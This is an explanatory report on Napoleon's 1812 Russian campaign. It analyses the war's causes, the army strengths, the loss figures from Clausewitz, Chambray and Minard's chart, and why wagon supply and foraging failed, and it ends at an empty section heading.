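# Napoleon's 1812 invasion of Russia: how distance, supply and time destroyed the Grande Armée

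## What was the 1812 campaign, and what did Napoleon need from it?

Napoleon I, Emperor of the French, invaded the Russian Empire on 24 June 1812, when his army crossed the river Niemen into what is now Lithuania. The Grande Armée, the multinational field army he had gathered for the invasion, reached Moscow in September, stayed for five weeks and turned back. The last of it recrossed the Niemen on 14 December. Mark, in *Napoleon's Invasion of Russia*, estimates that about a million people died, counting soldiers and civilians on both sides. Russians call the invasion the Patriotic War of 1812.

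### The quarrel over trade

Since 1806 Napoleon had been trying to defeat Britain by ruining its commerce. The British navy made an invasion hopeless, so he closed the ports of the Continent to British goods and required his allies to do the same. This embargo, the Continental System, could work only if every coastal state complied. After Napoleon beat the Russian army at Friedland in June 1807, Tsar Alexander I made peace with him at Tilsit and had to accept the embargo and recognise the Duchy of Warsaw, a French client state on Polish land bordering Russia. In return Napoleon promised to support him against the Ottoman Empire and approved a Russian invasion of Finland.

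The bargain hurt Russia, whose economy depended on exports. Britain had been its main trading partner, and the rouble fell. Foord (1914), in *Napoleon's Russian Campaign of 1812*, notes that the losses fell most heavily on the nobles and merchants, whose views were nearly the only public opinion in the country. Russia had other grievances too. Napoleon refused to promise in writing that he would not restore Poland. In 1810, while still ostensibly asking for the hand of Alexander's sister, he married an Austrian archduchess. He then annexed the coast of north-west Germany, including Oldenburg, whose ruling house had married into Alexander's family.

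Mark writes that Alexander left the Continental System on 31 December 1810. Foord, probably more accurately, describes only a trade decree that in effect shut out various French goods and let in colonial goods under a neutral flag. Napoleon still read it as an act of hostility.

It is harder to settle how far the trade quarrel caused the war and how far it only hastened it. Foord thinks that neither emperor had believed in the peace of 1807, and he cites the 100,000 French troops in Germany and Napoleon's remark to the Austrian minister Metternich that war with Russia lay in the nature of things. Foord is hostile to Napoleon, whom he calls a tyrant from the outset, but he also reports that some Russian ministers wanted to strike first in 1811, which gives some support to his view that both sides saw the war coming. In April 1812 Alexander made a last offer to satisfy Napoleon on commerce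 if the French left Prussia, which would create a neutral space between the two powers. Napoleon & Empire's *January 1812*, a chronology of the year, lists a Russian ultimatum under 24 April. Napoleon left the Russian ambassador without an answer for nearly three weeks, and then only sent to ask whether he had full powers to negotiate.

### Why he expected a short war

As Mark describes it, Napoleon wanted to destroy the Russian armies so that Alexander would have to submit and rejoin the embargo, and the rest of Europe would take note. He did not want Russian land, and he hoped to finish in three weeks.

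Napoleon's plan to force a peace by winning a battle was less foolish than it now looks. It had worked in 1807, when a single defeat led Alexander to negotiate within weeks. The Russian armies stood close to the frontier, one near Vilna (today's Vilnius) and another about 160 km to the south, and Napoleon meant to drive through Vilna and beat each before they could join. Foord adds that Napoleon had dominated Alexander at their meetings at Tilsit and Erfurt, and probably hoped to do so again. The Tsar also had a small but influential peace party around him, including his chancellor, his mother and his brother Constantine.

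All of this depended on the Russians accepting battle near the border. That was a reasonable expectation in the spring of 1812. According to Foord, the plans under discussion at Russian headquarters were based on meeting the French there on fairly equal terms. The Russians had not yet understood how many men were coming.

### The two armies

Estimates of the whole invading force, including later reinforcements, run from about 600,000 to 685,000 men. They differ largely because historians include different groups of troops. Mark divides the Grande Armée into a first line of 449,000 on the Niemen, a second line of about 165,000 to replace its losses, and a third of 60,000 to guard the rear. His total of 615,000 matches the first two lines, and adding the third would bring it to about 674,000. The first line matters most for the campaign itself, and counts of it agree well. Foord also gives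 nearly 450,000 men, 80,000 of them cavalry.

Slightly less than half of the 615,000 men in Mark's count were French. The others included 190,000 Germans, among them Prussians and Austrians whose governments had little choice about sending them, and 90,000 Poles and Lithuanians, many of whom hoped for a restored Poland. Mark doubts that many of the rest felt any enthusiasm for the cause.

The first wave crossed on a wide front. Maps ETC's *Napoleon's Invasion of Russia, 1812* marks the crossing places at Kovno (today's Kaunas), which Napoleon used, and at Grodno further south, which his brother Jérôme used. His stepson Eugène crossed between them. Separate corps covered the two flanks, one towards the Baltic and an Austrian one far to the south. In this report, "the main force" means the central group of corps that went on towards Moscow. HackerNoon's *Marches (continued)*, a reprint of a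 chapter of *On War* by the Prussian officer Carl von Clausewitz, puts it at 301,000 men at the frontier.

Clausewitz is also the best-known witness on the Russian side, which he joined at Vilna after leaving Prussian service rather than fight for Napoleon. He spoke no Russian, so he depended on what others at headquarters told him. In *The Campaign of 1812 in Russia*, he puts the three Russian armies in the west at 90,000, 50,000 and 30,000 men. With 10,000 Cossacks (irregular light cavalry), that makes 180,000, against an enemy of at least 350,000. Mark puts the same armies at 129,000, 58,000 and 43,000, or 230,000 in all. A round 200,000 is a reasonable middle figure, and on any of these counts Napoleon had roughly twice as many men.

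Clausewitz concluded that the Tsar had 600,000 men in pay but only about 420,000 actual troops, who were spread over Finland, Moldavia, the eastern frontiers, the garrisons and the depots. Many of them could come west, given time. Alexander had signed a peace with the Ottomans only in May, and Clausewitz thought that two months later Russia could have fielded 150,000 more men, nearly doubling its force on the frontier. Napoleon's advantage was therefore greatest in the first weeks. He had reserves too, but they had to march across Germany and Poland to reach him, and the distance grew with every week he advanced.

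Three Russian commanders matter for what follows:

- Mikhail Barclay de Tolly, the minister of war, led the First Western Army near Vilna and directed most of the retreat.
- Prince Peter Bagration, a fiery Georgian who wanted to attack, led the smaller Second Western Army to the south.
- Mikhail Kutuzov, a popular veteran of 67, took over the chief command from Barclay at the end of August.

The third army, under General Tormasov, stayed in the south to face the Austrians.

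### The road to Moscow and back

The dates below are for Napoleon's own movements, as far as Napoleon & Empire's *The French Invasion of Russia day by day* traces them; parts of the army passed earlier or later. The distances are straight lines from one of his stopping places to the next, calculated from the coordinates given there and rounded to the nearest 5 km, so the roads were longer. The distance for Borodino is based on Mark's figure of 120 km from Moscow.

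| Place | Km from the Niemen | On the way out | On the way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niemen at Kovno | 0 | 24 June | 14 December (last troops) |
| Vilna | 90 | 28 June | second week of December |
| Berezina crossing | 295 | not on his route | 26–29 November |
| Vitebsk | 410 | 28 July | not on his route |
| Smolensk | 535 | 18 August | 9 November |
| Borodino | 785 | 7 September | 29 October |
| Moscow | 905 | 14 September | left 19 October |
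| Maloyaroslavets | about 110 south-west of Moscow | not on his route | 24 October |

By Clausewitz's figures, the army covered about seventy German miles, roughly 527 km, from the Niemen to Smolensk in 52 days. The distance by road could be a good deal longer. Napoleon's route from Vilna to Vitebsk, through Sventsiany and Glubokoye, was at least 350 km, compared with 320 km in a straight line.

The march out took 82 days, and Napoleon's headquarters did not move for nearly half of them. He spent eighteen days in Vilna (probably too long, according to Napoleon & Empire), about two weeks in Vitebsk and six days in Smolensk. On the days he travelled, he averaged more than 20 km. That is a hard pace for men on foot to keep up, and the troops did not always rest when he did.

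Napoleon left Moscow heading south-west towards Kaluga, through country that the armies had not yet stripped, until a Russian force met his vanguard at Maloyaroslavets, a town of 1,500 people. The French took the town, but Napoleon gave up the southern route, turned north and rejoined his original road at Mozhaysk on 28 October. The next morning he crossed the battlefield of Borodino, where the dead still lay. From Smolensk he took a more southerly route than in the summer, through Krasny and Orsha, and reached the Berezina at a point where the Russians had destroyed most of the bridge. Vilna and the frontier lay beyond the river.

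### How an army of the time ate

Armies of Napoleon's day had three ways of getting food. A magazine was a fixed store of food, fodder or ammunition. Officials filled it before the campaign, and the army left it behind as it marched. A supply train was an organised group of wagons that carried those stores forward to the troops. Foraging meant living off the country, either by requisition, when officers ordered a district to hand over set quantities of grain and cattle, or by plunder.

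Magazines could not move, wagons needed roads and went only as fast as the animals pulling them, and villages had only the food their people had stored. French armies had gained much of their speed in the richer parts of Europe by foraging, because they did not have to wait for wagons. Napoleon did not expect this to work in Russia. "We can hope for nothing in that countryside," he wrote, as quoted by Mark, and he concluded that the army would have to take everything with it. He stocked depots in the Vistula valley, in Poland and Prussia, and assembled a train of 7,848 vehicles. These preparations did not feed the army, mostly because of what happened after it crossed the Niemen.

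Some of the trouble started earlier, as the army marched through the lands of Napoleon's own allies in Germany. Foord describes this march as organised plunder. The French officer de Fezensac met German peasants fifty leagues (well over 200 km) from home, driving carts loaded with the army's baggage or with crops it had looted from them. At Gumbinnen in East Prussia, Marshal Davout, whose corps had the best administration in the army, found too few supplies and ordered his men to pillage the town.

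The army also had to feed its horses, which pulled the guns and wagons and carried the cavalry. Foord counts nearly 200,000, including draft animals. A working horse eats very roughly 10 kg of fodder a day, perhaps ten times the weight of a soldier's bread. At that rate the horses needed some 2,000 tonnes a day, several times what the men did. If each of the army's 7,848 vehicles had carried a tonne of fodder, the whole train would have held about four days' supply. The wagon teams would also have eaten part of each load, and a larger part the longer the haul. The army therefore could not bring its fodder along, and the horses had to graze or eat the standing crops. If they died, the army could not move its guns or bread.

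The invasion began so late in the year because Napoleon needed fresh grass to add to his stores of forage. He had told Davout that he would not open the campaign until it had grown. Starting at the end of June left about four months before the cold, which was ample for a war of three weeks. Napoleon knew about the Russian winter and meant to finish before it came.

Distance also reduces the number of men an army can bring to battle, because it must leave some in towns and at bridges to guard its line of communication, the road that links it to its supply depots and reinforcements. These detachments may be doing useful work, but they are missing from the next battle. Foord judges that the largest army Napoleon had ever led was still too small for its task, and that its road was already short of guards when he set out from Smolensk for Moscow.

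The main force of the Grande Armée lost no major battle between the Niemen and Moscow. At Smolensk and at Borodino the Russians fought hard and then withdrew, and each time the French took the ground. The army's defeats on the way out came on the flanks, hundreds of kilometres from Napoleon. Tormasov crushed a Saxon detachment at Kobrin on 27 July, and a few days later the Russians had somewhat the better of a three-day fight at Kliastitsy, on the road to St Petersburg. The main force had begun with roughly twice its opponents' numbers, yet Napoleon had only about 100,000 men left when he quit Moscow, and by the middle of December hardly any of the main force was still in the ranks.

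## How many men were lost, and when?

Napoleon had lost about two thirds of his main force by the time he reached Moscow, and most of those men did not fall in battle. Much of what historians know about the pace of the loss comes from Georges de Chambray, a French artillery officer who served in the campaign. His history of it, published in the 1820s, gives the army's strength at successive dates. Clausewitz analyzed Chambray's figures briefly in *On War* and at more length in his own history of the campaign.

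### The count from the Niemen to Moscow

Clausewitz began with the corps that Napoleon meant to take to Moscow. Davout had 72,000 men, the Guard 47,000, Eugène 45,000 and the reserve cavalry 40,000. Marshal Ney's corps, the Poles, the Westphalians and the general staff brought the total to 301,000. To calculate the losses by each later date, Clausewitz subtracted the men sent elsewhere and those still in the ranks. By 15 August, at Smolensk, Napoleon had sent 13,500 men elsewhere and should have had 287,500 left. He had 182,000, so 105,500 were missing after 52 days.

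| Place and date | Detached | In the ranks | Missing so far | Share of the 301,000 missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niemen, 24 June | 0 | 301,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Smolensk, 15 August | 13,500 | 182,000 | 105,500 | 35% |
| Borodino, 7 September, before the battle | 27,000 | 130,000 | 144,000 | 48% |
| Moscow, 15 September | 13,000 | 90,000 | 198,000 | 66% |

The number of detached men falls at the end because two divisions, 16,000 strong, rejoined the army between Borodino and Moscow.

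In the chapter of *On War* that HackerNoon reprints, Clausewitz also gave daily loss rates of 1/150 of the original strength at the start, 1/120 later and 1/19 in the last period. Only the 1/150 follows from his own totals. The table below shows all three rates recomputed as fractions of the 301,000 men who crossed the Niemen and of the men still present when each stage began.

| Stage | Days | Lost | Lost per day | Daily share of the 301,000 | Daily share of men present at the start of the stage | Rate in *On War* |
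|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niemen to Smolensk | 52 | 105,500 | 2,030 | 1/148 | 1/148 | 1/150 |
| Smolensk to Borodino | 23 | 38,500 | 1,670 | 1/180 | 1/109 | 1/120 |
| Borodino to Moscow | 8 | 54,000 | 6,750 | 1/45 | 1/19 | 1/19 |

The 1/19 is correct as a share of the 130,000 men at Borodino. The 1/120 looks like a fairly inaccurate attempt to calculate a share of the 182,000 men at Smolensk. Clausewitz probably used different bases for the rates, then described them all in *On War* as shares of the original strength. His campaign history describes only the rate for the march to Smolensk that way.

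With the slip corrected, the number of men lost per day fell a little after Smolensk and then quadrupled with Borodino, rather than rising at every stage as *On War* has it. The chance that a man still in the ranks would be gone by the next day did rise throughout, from about 0.7% to 0.9% and then to more than 5%.

Clausewitz puts the distance from the Niemen to Moscow at 120 German miles of about 7.5 km each, so the army averaged 11 km a day, including halts.

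The HackerNoon text includes "the casualties in the battle" among the 144,000 missing men. If this means Borodino, it cannot be right, because the campaign history places the count before the battle, and 130,000 is roughly the number of men who went into it. The dead and wounded of Borodino therefore belong to the last stage, where Clausewitz used them to explain the jump in the rate of loss.

### Which of these numbers to trust

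The totals are more reliable than the rates, and the figure for the army's strength at Borodino is probably the most reliable of them. Chambray gave 133,819 men, and most later estimates lie between 120,000 and 135,000. *When Napoleon Ventured East*, a 2017 project by the Russian news agency TASS that compared older figures with modern Russian research, gives about 135,000.

The figure for Moscow is less certain. TASS puts the army at no more than 100,000 at Mozhaysk, shortly before the city. If the army had 100,000 men at Moscow instead of 90,000, the loss since Borodino falls from 54,000 to 44,000. This kind of error affects the last rate in the table most, because that rate covers only eight days.

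The starting figure has a different weakness, because it may include men who were present only on paper. Clausewitz warned that the corps "soon melted down" after the crossing, and that the two on the northern flank, Oudinot's and St Cyr's, never really mustered their paper strength of 65,000. His list of positions for 10 July still adds up to 434,000 men for the whole invasion force, against 439,000 at the frontier. Yet by then the advance had halted, because the army was hard to feed and eight days of cold rain had produced so many sick and stragglers (soldiers who had fallen out of their units and no longer fought). The July numbers must therefore be largely nominal. Chambray's figures show reasonably well how many men had gone by the middle of August, but not whether they went steadily over those 52 days or mostly in the first fortnight.

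Many stragglers caught up during the long halts at Vilna and Vitebsk, so a count taken just before a halt would have shown higher losses than one taken just after it.

### Battle and wastage

Wastage is the strength an army loses outside battle, through sickness, hunger, exhaustion, straggling and desertion. It accounted for nearly all the losses on the march to Smolensk. The HackerNoon chapter puts losses in action up to 15 August at no more than 10,000 men, because the only engagements worth mentioning were between Davout and Bagration, and between Napoleon's cavalry commander Murat and a Russian corps. That leaves about 95,000 sick and stragglers, nine out of ten of the missing.

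After that, fighting caused a larger share of the losses. The French lost roughly 10,000 men killed, wounded or captured at Smolensk and several thousand more at Valutino the next day, so battle may account for close to half of the 38,500 men lost before Borodino. The Grande Armée lost another 54,000 men between Borodino and Moscow, about 30,000 of them in the battle of Borodino itself, according to TASS.

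These add up to roughly 55,000 to 60,000 battle casualties on the way to Moscow, out of 198,000 men missing. Wastage accounted for the rest, more than two thirds. The split is rough, partly because a wounded man might recover and rejoin, and many of the wounded died of neglect. Clausewitz listed the lack of hospitals among the causes of the loss, along with the pace of the march, nights in the open, poor supply, the hot summer and Napoleon's way of attacking, which caused heavy casualties.

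Some of the men missing from the main army were serving elsewhere. Napoleon left regiments to garrison the towns between Smolensk and Moscow, and at Smolensk General Baraguay d'Hilliers formed a division from troops of this kind, including many convalescents and stragglers. Clausewitz thought their number trifling compared with the whole. He may well be right, but he gave no figure.

The main force lost about a third of its men to wastage in the seven weeks before Smolensk, which was not much worse than the wastage in a corps in central Germany the following year. The same chapter of *On War* describes General York's Prussian corps, which began the campaign of August 1813 with about 40,000 men and had 12,000 left at the battle of Leipzig in October. By Clausewitz's figures, 12,000 of the 28,000 men lost fell in the corps's main battles. The remaining 16,000, two fifths of the corps, were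 lost in other ways in a little over two months, although York's men marched back and forth across Silesia and Saxony without ever going very far.

### Minard's chart

Most people who know the losses of 1812 know them from a drawing that Charles Joseph Minard, a retired French inspector-general of bridges and roads, published on 20 November 1869. It shows the army as a band running from the Niemen to Moscow and back, with one millimetre of width for every 10,000 men. The band is red (now faded to ochre) for the advance and black for the retreat. It begins with 422,000 men, narrows to 100,000 at Moscow and ends with 10,000 at the Niemen.

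Minard named his sources on the sheet, and Grace describes them in *Lessons from ‘Losses from the Russian Campaign’*: the historian Adolphe Thiers, Chambray, the memoirs of Ségur and Fezensac, and the unpublished diary of an army pharmacist called Jacob. Minard and Clausewitz both used Chambray, so the chart is not an independent check on Clausewitz. Jacob had been the army's pharmacist only since 28 October, so his diary was presumably useful only for the retreat.

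The red band on Minard's map shrinks from 422,000 men to 100,000 at Moscow, but that drop includes 82,000 men who left early in two branches, of 22,000 and 60,000, and were alive and serving on the northern flank. Of the other 340,000 men, 240,000, or 71%, were gone by Moscow. That is close to the 66% in Clausewitz's figures, although Minard started with 39,000 more men and did not explain who they were. The 10,000 men at the end are not all survivors of Moscow, because 30,000 men from the north had rejoined the army shortly before the Berezina.

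Minard did explain that, to make the shrinking of the army easier to see, he had assumed that the troops of Marshal Davout and Prince Jérôme marched with it all along. In fact they took a southern route through Minsk and Mogilev and rejoined near Orsha and Vitebsk. Clausewitz puts 50,000 men under Davout at Minsk on 10 July and 61,000 under Jérôme further west, together more than a third of the main force. The band from Vilna to Vitebsk therefore shows far more men than any column on that road had, and some of the losses it shows took place far to the south.

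That stretch also has the biggest loss of the campaign on Minard's chart, from 340,000 men to 175,000. masswerk's *Observing Minard Observing Napoléon*, a close study of the chart's design, points out that on nearly every other leg the band keeps its width and then narrows in a step, but from Vilna to Vitebsk it tapers smoothly. The taper makes a loss of 165,000 men easy to overlook. It may only mean that Minard had no figures for the places in between.

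Minard also left out every date and temperature for the advance, so readers cannot use the chart to work out a daily rate of loss for the advance or see that the army marched through heat and rain. For the retreat he gave nine temperature readings, nearly all dated, between 18 October and 7 December. He did not mark the battles. masswerk argues convincingly that the design invites the reader to blame the cold, although by Minard's own numbers the army lost more men between Vilna and Vitebsk than on the whole way back from Moscow. Minard may also have overstated the cold. TASS compares his reading for 7 December, equal to −32.5 °C, with about −25 °C at the Vilna observatory that day, though the army was still on the road then and not in Vilna.

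Minard described his chart as showing losses in men, and its legend refers to the number of men present. Many people read it as a count of deaths, as Grace does when she calls the fall from over 400,000 to 10,000 a 97% "loss of life".

### Missing is not the same as dead

The returns do not separate well the reasons a soldier could be absent from the ranks. He might be dead, captured, sick in a hospital on the road, straggling but trying to catch up, or gone home. He might also be healthy and on a detachment, guarding a bridge for example. Davout left Vilna with some 50,000 men and had only 20,000 with him at Mogilev on 20 July, after sending 6,000 cavalry to the main army and making several other detachments. Some of the other 24,000 absent men had surely fallen out on the way, but Clausewitz did not say how many.

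The army grew during its five weeks in Moscow. Napoleon arrived with 90,000 men and left with 103,000, because convalescents and stragglers caught up and some fresh regiments joined. So at least some of the 198,000 missing men were alive and able to return when the army rested. More than 13,000 men must have joined or rejoined, because the army also lost men who fell sick in the city, died looking for food or fell in the fighting at Tarutino just before it left.

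On the retreat the distinction became harder to draw. Clausewitz counted only men under arms, and near Krasny the unarmed stragglers were almost as numerous as the soldiers. The 103,000 who left Moscow had fallen to 1,600 under arms when they crossed the Niemen in December, even though other corps had joined them on the way. By the end of January, 13,000 men of the central army had gathered behind the Vistula, 2,200 of them officers. Clausewitz took this as a sign that few stragglers had got out of Russia. It also means that about eight times as many men survived as were counted under arms at the Niemen, though some of them may have belonged to units that joined late.

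### The total for the whole invasion

Clausewitz estimated that 610,000 men of the Grande Armée, including its flanks and reinforcements, were sent into Russia and that 58,000 were back behind the Vistula in January 1813. He concluded that the other 552,000 remained in Russia "dead or prisoners". Of the 58,000, some 35,000 were Austrians and Prussians, most of whom had fought on the flanks and never gone near Moscow. His conclusion is too strong because it doesn't allow for deserters. Much of the Dutch contingent of about 20,000, for example, seems to have scattered rather than died, and some of its men later turned up in the new Dutch army.

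Modern accounts commonly put the dead at 300,000 to 350,000. One breakdown starts from 612,000 men who entered Russia and 112,000 who came back, and divides the 500,000 in between as follows:

| What became of them | Men |
|---|---|
| Killed in action | 100,000 |
| Died of other causes | 200,000 |
| Left sick in hospitals | 50,000 |
| Deserted | 50,000 |
| Taken prisoner | 100,000 |

These round numbers are estimates, and the groups overlap. When the Russians took a town with a French hospital in it, the patients became prisoners, and most prisoners soon died. Reports from 48 Russian provinces list 65,503 prisoners dead by February 1813 and 39,645 still held. Much of the difference between the estimates of 300,000 and 350,000 depends on whether historians include deaths in captivity, often put at 50,000, though the provincial reports suggest that figure is too low.

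On these figures, battle caused somewhat less than a third of the deaths, and that is probably an upper limit. In battles of the period, the wounded usually outnumbered the killed by about three to one, so 100,000 killed in action implies some 300,000 wounded, but the same estimates include only 180,000. The 100,000 most likely includes men who died of their wounds or were killed by Cossacks and peasants along the road.

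Estimates of the survivors differ even more than estimates of the dead, again mostly because historians are counting different people. Minard's 10,000 were the men who recrossed the Niemen at the end of the retreat. The 58,000 were the troops assembled in January, including Austrians and Prussians. TASS, following modern Russian historians, reports that 647,000 men took part, no more than 80,000 recrossed the river and another 110,000 were held prisoner by the Russians. That leaves 457,000, about 100,000 more than the highest common estimate of the dead. Some of the difference must be deserters, and some may be men who existed only on the rolls.

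Losses of horses and guns are less open to dispute than losses of men, some of whom deserted. Clausewitz counted 182,000 horses taken into Russia and perhaps 15,000 brought out, and 1,372 guns taken in and about 150 brought out. By November 1814 the Russians had collected 875 of the captured guns in Moscow. The army lost about nine tenths of its horses and guns, as it did of its men.

Russian losses were on a similar scale, although the Russians were fighting in their own country. TASS puts them at about 300,000, counting the men recruited during the war. The army that followed Napoleon from Kaluga to Vilna shrank from 120,000 men to 30,000 on the way, according to the chapter that HackerNoon reprints. Clausewitz thought it common knowledge that few of these losses came in combat.

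## Why could neither wagons nor the countryside feed the army?

Napoleon had prepared more food for this campaign than for any before it, but his men were short of bread within two weeks of crossing the Niemen. Hunger contributed greatly to the sickness and exhaustion that shrank his army before it reached Smolensk.

### Stores and wagons

Napoleon's troops had nearly starved in East Prussia and Poland in the winter of 1806–07. Caldwell (2014), in *Harsh Climates, Poor Transportation, and Irregular Warfare*, lists the causes: a country too poor to feed large armies, mud so deep that horses sank to their bellies, Prussian partisans along the 540-mile (about 870 km) supply road from Mainz, and corruption. The soldiers blamed the contractors, because shoes meant for reinforcements turned up on the black market. In March 1807 Napoleon set up a military transport corps, the Train des Équipages,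 organised in battalions like the rest of the army. It worked well in Austria in 1809, but there it had good roads, short distances, river barges and fertile country.

Napoleon greatly enlarged the corps for the Russian campaign. Writers who give its strength as 7,848 vehicles usually count 20 battalions, while Foord counts 26. By Foord's account, most battalions had 252 four-horse wagons carrying 1,500 kg each, four battalions had 600 light carts each with loads of 600 kg, and another four had 600 ox-wagons each with loads of 1,000 kg. At full strength that makes about 9,300 vehicles and 10,600 tonnes. *Napoleon's Logistics; or How Napoleon Learned to Worry about Supply* (Jelineo, 2012) gives 9,200 tons for the same 26 battalions. The lower figures are probably closer to what Napoleon had, since the train was short of draft animals from the start.

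The wagon train was backed by nine magazines between Warsaw and Königsberg, and five supply routes led to them from the Rhine. The magazine at Danzig held enough for 400,000 men and 50,000 horses for 50 days. A soldier's daily ration was about 800 g of bread, nearly 300 g of meat and some vegetables or rice, so the bread alone for those 50 days weighs 16,000 tonnes. The fodder weighs another 25,000 tonnes, although it was enough for only about a quarter of the army's horses.

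Danzig lies about 340 km west of Kovno in a straight line. Boats could carry stores most of the way, through the lagoons of the Baltic coast and up the Niemen, far more cheaply than wagons could by road. Davie (2021), in *The Economics and Logistics of Horse-drawn Armies*, quotes Adam Smith's comparison that a ship with six or eight men carried as much between London and Edinburgh as fifty wagons with a hundred men and four hundred horses. The army lost this advantage beyond Kovno, because the river Vilia, which joins the town to Vilna, proved too shallow for loaded barges and everything had to go on by road.

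Napoleon tried to reduce the load on the wagons by having herds of cattle follow the army. He also intended his men to eat the oxen that pulled the wagons once the loads were used up. Foord calls this foolish, because overworked draft cattle are unfit to eat, and the beef herds also lost condition quickly on bad fodder. As the army advanced, Napoleon set up more magazines at Kovno, Vilna and Minsk, and later at Vitebsk, Orsha and Smolensk. Their supplies still had to come from the rear by wagon or from the surrounding farms.

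### How far a wagon can carry food

Suppose that a supply wagon starts with P kilograms, that its team eats c kilograms a day from the load, and that it covers v kilometres a day. To reach an army d kilometres away it needs d/v days, and it needs as many again to come back. Its horses eat 2dc/v kilograms on the way, and the army receives

P − 2dc/v.

The amount a wagon delivers falls linearly with distance and reaches zero at d = Pv/2c. From that distance on, the horses eat the whole load.

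Foord puts the load of a four-horse wagon at 1,500 kg. Davie gives each horse's dry ration of oats, hay and straw as 10 kg a day, or 40 kg for the team. The speed is less certain, since Davie lists 32 km a day for a light French baggage wagon of 1812 and Jelineo gives only about 10 miles (16 km) for the supply train. At 25 km a day, roughly midway between the two, the horses would eat the whole load on a round trip to a point 469 km away (1,500 × 25 / 80).

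The table shows how much a wagon leaving Kovno could deliver along Napoleon's route, under three sets of assumptions. It uses the straight-line distances from the table of his march, and the roads were longer, so the real deliveries would have been smaller.

| | Vilna (90 km) | Vitebsk (410 km) | Smolensk (535 km) | Moscow (905 km) | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 kg, 40 kg a day, 25 km a day | 1,212 kg | 188 kg | 0 | 0 | 469 km |
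| The same, with half the fodder from grazing | 1,356 kg | 844 kg | 644 kg | 52 kg | 938 km |
| Unpaved road: 880 kg, 40 kg a day, 16 km a day | 430 kg | 0 | 0 | 0 | 176 km |

If roadside grass supplied half of a team's food, the wagon could go twice as far. In theory, a team that lived entirely on grass could go any distance, but horses need many hours a day to eat their fill, and the wagon stands still while they graze. At 12 km a day, the round trip from Kovno to Smolensk would have taken about 90 days, longer than Napoleon took to reach Moscow.

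Bad roads reduced both the wagons' loads and their speed. The figure of 880 kg assumes that the French load fell in the same proportion as in a British commissary's rule of 1795, which Davie also reports. Under that rule, a four-horse wagon should carry 1,360 kg on paved roads and 800 kg on unpaved ones. If the French wagons carried 880 kg and made 16 km a day, they could hardly have supplied an army far beyond Vilna, let alone at Vitebsk.

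The formula is only an illustration, since it leaves out the drivers' food, the breakdowns and the horses that died. Depots along the road remove the limit only if nearby farmers fill them, because otherwise their fodder also has to arrive by wagon.

An army can extend its range by taking its wagons along and emptying them as it goes, but it must then find food at the end of the march or face ruin. John Moore, a historian of the American Civil War whom Davie cites, calculated that 4,105 wagons could supply a typical army 160 km from its magazine by shuttling back and forth, or sustain it for 280 km by marching with it. Napoleon similarly ordered 18 days of provisions and a six-day reserve to go with the troops, according to Jelineo. If they began eating these at the Niemen, the food would have run out about 18 July, two days after he left Vilna.

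Distance also raises the number of wagons an army needs. In the Seven Years War, Prince Ferdinand of Brunswick had to feed his troops from Kassel, 135 km away. He calculated that he needed 2,400 wagons on the road out and another 2,400 on the way back, but all of Hesse could provide only 2,400.

### The first weeks

The army crossed the Niemen in great heat. Murat's cavalry set a fast pace, and Napoleon was in Vilna four days after the crossing. At 16 km a day, the supply wagons would have needed about six days to cover the 90 km to Vilna on a good road.

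Earlier armies made long halts in camp, which gave their wagons time to catch up. Davie shows that convoys relied on these halts because they moved only a little faster than the troops. By his count, the Austrian army of 1757 marched 1.4 days a week while in the field and covered 18 km, while the French in 1812 marched 3.9 days a week and covered 57 km. The French marched hardly any farther per day than the Austrians, but they halted much less often.

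Torrential rain followed the heat at the end of June, and the temperature fell sharply. The Polish study *Nie tylko „Generał Mróz”* (2020) stresses that bad weather troubled both armies from the first days of the war, long before winter. The roads were mostly dirt tracks, and the standard French wagon was too heavy for them, so wheels sank and axles broke. A German baggage wagon of similar capacity weighed 1,250 kg empty and nearly three tonnes loaded. The supply train shared these tracks with the guns, the ammunition wagons and the officers' private carriages, probably 25,000 vehicles in total according to Foord.

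The horses suffered even more than the men. They had worked hard since the spring, many were too young, and the wagons carrying their oats were stuck behind them. Riders and drivers cut whatever grew beside the road, which at the end of June was often unripe rye. Green, wet grain ferments in a horse's gut, and because horses cannot vomit, the gas can kill them. After forced marches in cold rain, a day or two of this feed was enough to do so. Ségur, a general on Napoleon's staff, wrote in his memoirs that ten thousand horses died on the march to Vilna and in the camps that followed. His figure is round and he tended to dramatize, but other witnesses also describe roads lined with dead horses.

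As horses died, it became harder to keep the others alive. When the artillery ran short of teams, its officers took horses from the supply train, which then brought up less fodder. According to Foord, Murat overworked the cavalry's horses from the beginning, and many troopers looked after them badly. The reserve cavalry alone had entered Russia with 40,000 men, but when the central army began its retreat in October, only 15,000 horsemen in all its corps still had a mount.

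The long halts at Vilna and Vitebsk gave the wagons, which fell behind when the army moved fast, a chance to catch up. But Jelineo points out that Napoleon's system worked only while the army was moving, because each day brought the troops to fresh villages. The system failed when they stayed in one place, because they soon finished the local food and the wagon train was never large enough to replace it.

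### Why foraging had worked in 1805

Supply arrangements were far from perfect even in the campaign that ended at Austerlitz in December 1805, the usual example of an army living successfully off the country. Napoleon ordered 700,000 rations of biscuit for the march from the Channel to the Rhine, and according to Jelineo about 380,000 arrived in time. He needed some 4,500 carts and had a fifth of them. The horses went short of fodder while still in France.

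Across the Rhine, each division's supply officers told the local authorities how many men and horses were coming, and where and when to deliver the food. Suppliers received receipts that the French treasury was to honour later. If too little arrived, the troops took the rest. The 16,000 people of Heilbronn produced 85,000 rations of bread, 24,000 pounds of salt and 3,600 bushels of hay. Davout's corps built up a reserve for six to nine days. The troops were to treat the inhabitants as if they were French, according to the blog The Other Side of History (2025).

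Living off the land depended on space. In 1805 the army advanced on a front of about 100 miles (160 km), so each corps had its own villages. Around 9 October, as it closed in on the Austrians near the Danube, the front shrank to 45 miles and the troops ran short of food. They were then lucky to capture Austrian magazines at Memmingen, Augsburg and other towns. Discipline also lapsed at times. The Other Side of History, following the military historian Martin van Creveld, describes cavalry riding ahead and eating the food in villages assigned to the infantry. Napoleon set up a magazine at Augsburg with three million rations, and another at Braunau. By late November the army was struggling again, and its victory at Austerlitz on 2 December came at a good moment.

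The Austrian campaign had two further advantages over the Russian one. It began at the end of September, when the barns were full. In 1812 the army reached Lithuania weeks before the harvest, which Caldwell dates to August, so the villages had only what was left of the previous year's grain. Southern Germany also had far more villages than Lithuania.

### What a thin population could feed

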